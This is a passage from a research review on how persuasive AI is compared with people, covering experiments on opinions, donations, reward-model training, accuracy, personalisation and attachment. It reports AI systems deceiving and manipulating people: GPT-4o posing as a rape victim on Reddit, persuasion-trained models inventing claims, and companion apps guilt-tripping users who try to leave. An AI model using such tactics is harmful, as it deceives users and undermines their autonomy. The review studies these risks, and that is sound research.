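| Elite debaters | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
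| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points on average. It moved them more than human persuaders did on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed, although people who already agreed had less room to move. Of those who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

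People differ in persuasive skill. The tournament's winners did 2.5 points better than random laypeople, and debaters did better still. But AI's lead over random laypeople is larger than a coached champion's.

Suppose the charity's volunteers persuade about as well as the random laypeople, while the campaign employs professional canvassers. The campaign then gains 2.2 points more per conversation. If both switch to the same AI, the campaign loses this advantage in skill, so the charity benefits more from the switch. That would narrow the gap between them, although the campaign could still start far more conversations.

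Group averages could hide a few very persuasive individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was. They made 318 estimates for 275 people in the first two experiments, because they measured some debaters both before and after coaching. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments.

A random layperson held only about eight conversations and a debater about 18, so luck has a large effect on individual results. To account for this, the researchers pulled each estimate towards the group's average, which also makes it harder to detect an exceptionally persuasive person. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, but about 16 would be expected by chance even if everyone were exactly as good as AI. Someone may be better than AI at this task, but these experiments provide no evidence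 that anyone is.

The human persuaders were no more persuasive in conversations where they said they had relied more on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions than in those where they relied on facts. The former made up 71 per cent of their conversations, and AI's lead in them was 6.0 points.

### Could people learn from the AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether persuaders could improve by studying AI, as people did in some board games after computers overtook the best players. They invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point.

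After coaching, the debaters wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point, but the interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved. AI outperformed the debaters by 6.0 points in the first experiment alone, and the coached debaters by 4.1 points in the second. However, the coached debaters tied with an AI limited to human speed and message length.

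The course lasted only eight hours, and the participants already had an average of nine years' experience in competitive debating. A longer course might help more, or might suit beginners better. Still, this one was not enough for the participants to catch up, and few campaigns could give their staff even this much help.

### Donations

Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in the fourth experiment because earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes do not always match its effects on actions. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, typically for ten minutes, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

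Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 per cent (1.5 to 11.6), a difference of 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking with Claude, and those who donated gave more. The researchers describe AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from close to zero to almost double the estimate.

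Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the result is overstated, because the donations were fractions of a pound and people may decide differently about larger sums. The firm's figures support this objection. Its real donors gave an average of about £36.50 each, whereas participants in the experiment could give at most £1, from money they had just received. The canvassing would also have been uneconomic as real fundraising, since ten minutes of a canvasser's time, at £140 an hour, cost about £23 and brought in less than 7 pence more than a neutral chat.

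Even so, the participants gave up money they could have kept, so they were not just saying what the researchers wanted to hear. The experiment is good evidence that AI's lead extends to small, immediate actions. Whether it extends to a monthly donation or a vote is still unknown.

### Most of the effect faded

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the three experiments on attitudes rated the same statements again. AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger (0.5 to 2.4).

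About four and a half months after their conversations, participants in the donation experiment received another £1 and again chose how much to give. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

A shift of 1.9 points is small, but it came from a single 14-minute conversation ten months earlier. It is further evidence that participants were not just trying to please the researchers, since they would have little reason to keep that up for so long. The AI's effect faded no faster than that of human persuaders. About 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5 per cent for people.

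Nobody measured these opinions between the end of the conversation and the fifth month, so the effect may have halved within a week or lasted for most of the summer. The difference would matter a great deal to a campaign, which can choose to talk to voters just before they vote. An earlier experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), which Linch cites, followed people up sooner. Conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent, and the reduction was still there two months later. That experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether a person would have done as well.

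### Text, strangers and paid volunteers

All these conversations took place in writing, which suits a language model better than it suits a canvasser. Canvassers could not use their voice or face, or show effort by turning up in person, and none of the experiments compared AI with canvassers on the doorstep. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may do better in person, but they point to other research that found only small benefits from using video instead of text in political messages.

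The human persuaders were also strangers to their audience. A message from a friend or family doctor can be unusually effective, so AI may not be more persuasive than people the audience already trusts. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also have done better than the debaters and canvassers.

Some of the rules held back the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text. The persuaders also could not type while they waited for a reply, so they had to write every message from scratch during the conversation. A campaign worker texting voters could paste in a prepared answer with all the figures. The debaters tied with AI once it wrote at their speed, so prepared answers would probably make a difference, and AI's lead over a well-equipped team may be smaller than the table suggests.

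The participants were volunteers, paid about £12 an hour. In Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), the psychologist Tom Stafford points out that people can choose whether to open themselves to persuasion, and that these participants had agreed to give it 14 minutes. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI can outdo seasoned campaigners in an experiment but thinks attention is harder to win. Human persuaders need attention too, so this objection is more about how much either AI or people would achieve outside an experiment than about which is more persuasive.

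Experiments may also underestimate how persuasive AI can be. Researchers have ethical limits that someone using AI dishonestly would ignore, and published tests lag behind the newest models. Linch contrasts two tests of GPT-4o on arguments like those in a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's own test, raters put its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers from Zurich secretly had it post on the forum itself, where it posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and reached the 98th percentile. Much of its persuasion there was manipulation, so the result does not show that GPT-4o gave better reasons than people did.

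Linch places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional, despite its results against debaters and canvassers. The rating covers a much wider set of abilities than those experiments tested, including building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies. An AI could be more persuasive than a champion debater in a 14-minute text conversation and still be worse than an ordinary salesperson at keeping a client for ten years. Linch also gives more weight to AI's apparently modest effects in the world than to experiments.

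### Why the earlier ties and the later wins are compatible

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, interprets the results as a trend over time, with models first catching up with ordinary people and then overtaking experts. The earlier studies did use weaker models. Of the 12 comparisons in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none used a model as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Models have probably become more persuasive since then, but the meta-analysis is poor evidence for this because it found no clear advantage for the newer models it covered.

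The format also changed, from single messages in seven of the 12 comparisons to live conversations in all of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Simon reports that in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations with AI were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than single messages, depending on the model.

Being able to answer objections in a conversation doesn't by itself explain why AI was more persuasive, because people can do that too. AI must gain more from conversation than people do, perhaps because it writes faster. Speed gives it no advantage over a consultant who can spend days on a single message. But in a live conversation, AI and human persuaders both have to reply while the other person waits, so a faster writer can put much more into each reply.

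The difference in persuasiveness between AI and people averaged zero but varied between studies. Claude clearly beat people in the quiz, while AI did worse than people in some others. GPT-4 had beaten professional consultants on some issues even with single messages. The later experiments tested AI under conditions that suit it: recent models, live text conversations and instructions that had worked well in earlier research. A deployer who uses AI only to write leaflets may therefore gain much less than one who can get people to talk to it.

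## What makes AI persuasive?

In text conversations, AI seems to persuade people mainly by making many factual claims quickly. Instructions and extra training can make it more persuasive, but they have often also made it less accurate. People may also argue back less when they believe they are talking to a machine.

### Which changes help most

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with several universities on the largest study of this question, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants in Britain, some of whom took part more than once. They discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The researchers randomly varied which model people talked to, what instructions it had, whether it had information about them, and whether it had extra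 training in persuasion.

The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect. The figure for computing power is a prediction from the trend across models.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of an older one (August 2024) | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward modelling, with open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
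| Ten times the computing power in a model's initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Reward modelling, with commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers report that post-training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions up to 27 per cent. On average, their reward modelling, a form of post-training, increased the persuasive effect of the Llama models by about 32 per cent and that of the commercial models by about 6 per cent.

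Model size mattered less than many people had feared. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same post-training, ten times the computing power made them 1.8 points more persuasive. Among models that companies had post-trained, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

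According to the trend, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about 3.2 points. That is less than the 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their post-training. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed, so they can't tell whether it meant to make the model more persuasive.

### How to train a model to persuade

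The researchers tried two kinds of post-training. The simpler one, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate examples. They trained Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but this added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

Reward modelling, which uses a second model to predict how much a reply will change the reader's opinion, worked better. The researchers trained this reward model on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how much each participant's opinion had changed. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The persuading model itself stayed the same. Burtell and Woodside had described much the same technique in 2023 as a reason to expect persuasive AI.

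*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that reward modelling increased the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) conclude that very small models that anyone can obtain can match huge commercial ones.

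That conclusion needs some qualification, because the reward model that selected which of the small model's messages to send was a version of GPT-4o, a large commercial model, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. The training data were not cheap either. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours, and paying participants £12 an hour for that time would cost about £100,000.

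Reward modelling did much less for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for selecting among them to make much difference. In these experiments, it therefore narrowed the gap between weak and strong models.

### Facts worked better than stories

Models were instructed to use one of eight approaches. Some came from research on human persuasion, such as telling personal stories or "deep canvassing", which means drawing out someone's views at length before offering arguments. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, which ties an issue to the listener's own values, both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

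Listening may still help human canvassers persuade. The researchers point out that these approaches may work less well for AI than for humans, for example because people see AI as less empathetic.

Models also rely on facts when nobody has asked them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined everyday conversations in which users wanted information or advice. The models used persuasive techniques in nearly all of them, mostly appeals to logic or numbers, though they used more emotional ones when the subject was mental health. The study looked at what the models wrote, so it doesn't show how many users changed their minds.

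*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* counted the checkable claims in each conversation to find out why facts worked. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight approaches, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness between all the versions tested, and 75 per cent among models that companies had post-trained.

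The number of claims doesn't fully explain what makes AI persuasive, though. Reward modelling gave the Llama models a 2.3-point gain but added only about 1.2 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, these would explain less than 0.4 points of the gain, so the reward model was probably picking replies that were better in some other way.

### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues directly tested how much speed matters. In their first experiment, the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second.

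In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and told them to write about as much as a debater. Models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the AI persuaders' average of 55 words was close to the debaters'.

The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 5.5). It tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). Checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Conversations with the slowed AI had almost as many turns as those with the unrestricted AI, so participants did not give up on it.

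Slowing the AI also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points each. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much. This fits the idea that the AI became less persuasive mainly because it gave people less information.

The researchers assigned the slowed and unrestricted AI at random, so the restrictions must have caused the drop. But the experiment changed speed and length together, and shorter messages also contain fewer claims and examples, so it can't show which of these differences mattered.

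### What the link between claims and persuasion shows

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 sets of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. A straight line relating each set's average number of claims to its average persuasive effect accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in effect between the sets (R² = 0.89). The line fitted people about as well as it fitted AI, so groups of human debaters who made more claims were also more persuasive.

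The line uses a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. Each extra claim therefore seems to add less than the one before.

The R² of 0.89 measures how well a line fits 13 averages, not how much claims explain why any one person changed their mind. Averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of the differences between individuals, and with so few averages, a line can fit very well even if claims predict little about a single conversation.

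The R² also can't show that claims cause persuasion, because nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. The persuaders who made the most claims also tended to write more and faster. When the researchers considered the number of claims and the number of words together, claims were the better predictor, which is some evidence that length alone doesn't explain the persuasion.

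If claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might persuade the listener a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, such as what the aid budget does for a country where she has family. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them.

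The debaters' results don't fit this pattern well. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies that they made fewer than five after coaching. The slowed AI made about 12 but only tied with them. On a logarithmic scale, the step from five claims to 12 is nearly as large as the step from 12 to 37, which went with a gain of 4.2 points. The debaters were probably doing something else well that a count of claims doesn't capture.

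The explanation may also apply better to opinions than to actions. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act politically.

### The cost in accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, another AI checked 466,769 claims made by the models against the web and rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

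But accuracy generally fell as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The newer version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Reward modelling reduced the accuracy of the Llama models by about 2 points. Supervised fine-tuning, which had not made them more persuasive, made them about 5 points more accurate.

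The researchers then estimated how persuasive an AI could be if a deployer combined the most effective model, instructions and training. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by an average of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. They contained an average of 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16 per cent. This amounts to about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an ordinary conversation.

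False claims don't seem to make AI more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, across all the experiments, models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model trying to supply ever more facts may run out of reliable ones.

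Listeners do little to discourage inaccurate claims. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how far participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. A charity that checks its figures may make fewer claims than a campaign that doesn't, and voters are unlikely to give it credit for its accuracy. This favors the less scrupulous side, which need not be the richer one.

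Accuracy could suffer more when training changes the persuading model itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used reward modelling only to choose between drafts. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) instead trained small Qwen models by trial and error, rewarding them only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, the models made up about one claim per game at first and more than six after 100 rounds of training. They also became pushier, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". Simulated listeners may be easier to fool than people, but training that rewards only persuasion does nothing to discourage false claims that the listener can't recognise.

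### Why people argue back less

How listeners respond also affects how persuasive AI is. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which Tomaino and Jung had people discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to another person, and others believed they were talking to an AI. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the opinion the participant first gave.

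People who thought their partner was an AI disagreed less, used words such as "but" and "however" less often, and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone else's mind but see an AI's position as fixed, so arguing with it seems pointless. Arguing makes people harder to persuade because they have to think of more reasons for what they already believe.

Three further results support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. Tomaino reports that the advantage also shrank when participants only read a message, and so couldn't argue with either a person or an AI.

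Other studies have not always found that people respond differently when they think they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites an experiment by Boissin and colleagues on conspiracy beliefs, in which the AI was about as persuasive when people thought it was human as when they thought it was an AI. This may be because people will defend a conspiracy theory against anyone, but will argue about exercise only when they expect to win.

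In their own experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 people in Britain talk to a campaign's chatbot. It moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent notice that it was AI. This comparison is weak evidence for or against Tomaino's explanation, because at least 98 per cent of participants recognised the chatbot as AI even without a label. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. This group reported arguing back more, and the effect fell to 6.3 points.

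People may lower their guard with a chatbot partly because they don't expect it to try to persuade them. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments by Lu, Tormala and colleagues in which people were more open to an opposing view when it came from AI. Participants considered AI better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

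This could also partly explain what happened when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down. Participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like, so if Tomaino is right, they would have argued with it more. The slower pace also gave them more time to think of objections. Both would have made the AI less persuasive even if the number of claims had no effect.

### What this means for inequality

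If AI's advantage comes from volume and training, it is much easier to transfer than personal charisma. A gifted speaker can't pass her skill on to a colleague, and she can hold only one conversation at a time. Charisma also made surprisingly little difference in these text conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that individual ability varied by a standard deviation of about 0.7 points within each group of human persuaders. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by five times as much, so a campaign could gain more from its choice of chatbot than from its choice of canvasser.

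Some of the advantage is easy to copy. An instruction to use facts and evidence takes a few sentences, and the charity can use it as easily as the campaign can. Reward modelling is harder to copy because it needs thousands of conversations with a record of how far each one changed someone's mind. An organisation that already talks to millions of people could collect these much more easily than a small charity. But once someone has trained a reward model, others can use it if they get a copy. Hackenburg and colleagues have withheld most of their transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

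A developer or a messaging platform could also limit the advantage by restricting how much a chatbot writes and how fast. In the experiment, this removed AI's lead over coached debaters. But a campaign could still run thousands of copies of the restricted chatbot at once, each about as persuasive as a coached debater, so the campaign would keep most of its advantage in reach.

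## Does intimacy give AI more influence?

A chatbot can list facts about foreign aid without having any information about the reader. Intimacy would be a further advantage, and it can mean three things: having information about a person, having their trust, or mattering to them emotionally. An AI can have one of these without the others. For example, a voter might tell her favourite chatbot that she is a nurse, but not trust it on foreign aid or mind if it disappeared.

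In experiments, knowing a few facts about someone has made AI only slightly more persuasive. People do become attached to AI, but researchers have hardly tested whether attachment makes people easier to persuade.

### Knowing facts about a person

The best-known evidence that knowing personal details about someone helps AI persuade them comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In 600 debates, 900 Americans argued about questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers chose each person's side at random and matched them with either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

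The table compares three kinds of opponent with a human opponent who had no personal data. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of ending closer to the opponent's view | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
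| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Odds that are 81.2 per cent higher are 1.812 to 1, which gives the finding that GPT-4 won 64.4 per cent of the debates that weren't tied (1.812 ÷ 2.812). Human debaters gained nothing detectable from the same data, perhaps because they had to read and use it in limited time.

Because of a calculation error, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew the article's claim that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it. The odds were 48.7 per cent higher with the data, but the interval runs from −2.9 to 127.6 per cent, so the data may have helped a lot or not at all. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than ordinary people, but not that the data were the reason.

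Larger studies have found small benefits from personalisation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested three methods: giving models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, training models on conversations that included nine more facts about each person, and using a reward model that took all this into account when choosing replies. The average gain was about 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point.

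Smaller studies of personalisation have had mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in only one of two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both, so a deployer with bad data might do better to use generic appeals. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a personalised AI debater was less persuasive than a plain one, but an AI that combined personalisation with statistics, some of them fabricated, was more persuasive than either.

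Chance could explain much of the difference between the GPT-4 debates and the larger studies, since there were only 150 debates with each kind of opponent. The format may also have made personal data unusually useful. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so a lot depended on which argument it picked. The researchers suspect that the data helped it pick better arguments, because its style hardly changed when it had the data. A chatbot that writes hundreds of words per reply can make several arguments, and one of them may suit the reader even without personal data.

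Debaters also argued for a side they might not believe in, so GPT-4 learned little about their real views. In an ordinary conversation, people say what they think and why, and a chatbot soon learns about their views even if it starts with no information.

None of these experiments gave AI anything like the years of messages, purchases and searches that a large company may hold. Knowing someone's personality or moral values might also help AI persuade them more than knowing their age or party. But if the small estimates are right, the campaign's file on each voter does little to make its chatbot more persuasive. The file would still help the campaign decide whom to contact. Burtell and Woodside argued that personal data favours whoever already holds it, but the charity would be at less of a disadvantage than they expected.

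### Being trusted

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether a friendly manner makes AI more persuasive. The 407 participants, all in Britain, imagined a city that was planning a flood barrier. They decided whether to approve the money that experts had recommended setting aside for the project's risks. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks.

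The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, in one of four styles. The warm versions added praise and emojis, and the tailored versions explained the arguments with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies. The researchers used a scale from 0 to 100 to measure how far people's confidence in the experts fell.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each reduced its effect by about 7 points. The assistant that was both warm and tailored was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that analogies about someone's hobby may have weakened arguments about a flood budget.

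Neither style significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant, so the experiment can't show what effect more trust would have had. People who rated the assistant as competent did lose more confidence in the experts, but they gave those ratings after the conversation and may have rated it highly because it had already convinced them.

People also followed the assistant's lead when it had no friendly touches. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54 to 60 per cent rejected it afterwards, depending on the assistant's style, while only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The study had no group that decided twice without an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. The city was also invented, so a bad decision had no real consequences.

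*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected how much people trusted it and how empathetic it seemed, but did not consistently change what they gave. These experiments all tested friendly chatbots that participants had no history with. Someone who has had good advice from the same assistant for a year may trust it in a way that greetings and emoji can't reproduce.

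### Mattering to someone

AISI and the University of Oxford ran the largest experiment on attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

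The researchers changed the AI's manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the internal activity of a Llama model. Adding it made the model act as if it wanted a relationship, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in the user's life, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers could set the strength of the effect precisely. They also varied whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

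At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 0-to-100 scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was only 4 points. Yet over the month, the relationship-seeking versions made people 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended and 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future (3.2 to 8.5). Across all versions, sadness at parting grew by about 1.9 points a week on average, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI.

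In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about AISI's research, Gausen sums this up as people seeking more companionship from AI even as they enjoyed it less. But the experiment fixed the number of conversations, so the result mostly reflects what people said they wanted. The one test of behaviour came at the end, when participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had only one conversation, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the one-off and month-long studies.

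About 23 per cent of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, about one more person developed this pattern. The most common other pattern was a rise in both wanting and liking. Moderate warmth created the most attachment, and very strong warmth put people off. Typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the level of warmth that had the largest effect. Using a relationship-seeking AI for a month made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health.

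Two results come close to measuring influence. The first is a reliance score that combines acting on the AI's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it. Relationship-seeking by the AI raised this score by 2.7 points, and talking about personal matters instead of policy raised it by 8.6. The second is that people who spent a month with relationship-seeking versions became 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious, while a single conversation had no such effect. However, this belief is about AI itself, and the AI had been talking as though it had feelings.

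### When users try to leave

Companion apps sell friendship or romance with a chatbot, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion before saying it was leaving.

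Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used emotional tactics to try to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never used such tactics, so a companion can work without them.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. They took the five manipulative replies from the real apps. The last column gives the effect on time in standard deviations.

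| Companion's reply to the farewell | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent | Effect on time (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | – |
| Hinting at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 1.02 |
| Demanding an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 0.44 |
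| Pleading that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 0.38 |

The hint worked best because it made people curious. It plays on the fear of missing out and practically requires a reply, so some of the extra messages were just people asking what the companion wanted to say. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. Many people who stayed were annoyed or being polite to a machine. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

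These tactics don't seem to need a relationship. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Neither is long enough to form much of a bond, so pleading might be more effective with someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

A company that uses crude tactics also risks losing users. Another 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The ratings were 46 out of 100 for a neutral reply, 70 for the plea and 74 for the grabbed arm. The hint, which was the most effective tactic, scored only 43, so users would be unlikely to leave because of it.

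### From attachment to persuasion

Researchers have measured attachment to AI far better than any political or commercial use of that attachment. De Freitas and colleagues found that participants chatted for up to 82 extra seconds, but nobody used that time to try to sell them anything or change their views. Kirk and colleagues had some people discuss British policy with the same AI for a month, but their main results cover attachment and wellbeing, not whether anyone's policy opinions changed.

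A direct test would let people form a bond with a companion over some months, then have it argue for cutting the aid budget or recommend a particular bank. Researchers would compare its effect with that of an equally capable chatbot the person had just met. *Talk2AI* (2026) covers part of this by measuring persuasion in each of four rounds of persuasive conversations with 770 Italians, but repeated debates are not the same as a friendship.

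An AI may have more influence over people who feel close to it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that active users of Replika, a companion app, rated their AI as closer and more supportive than a close friend. They expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology they were asked about, and only a pet ranked higher. Users might respond to a companion's recommendation more as they would to a friend's advice than to an advertisement.

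On the other hand, an AI companion that starts campaigning can drive users to delete the app, just as a friend who does so can lose the friendship. Familiarity alone may also add little influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, people used an assistant for two months and its hidden arguments barely changed their views, although it was not designed to be a companion.

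### Do manipulative tactics work?

One worry is that intimacy could make an AI's use of guilt, fear and pressure more effective. Google DeepMind tested such tactics without intimacy in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy.

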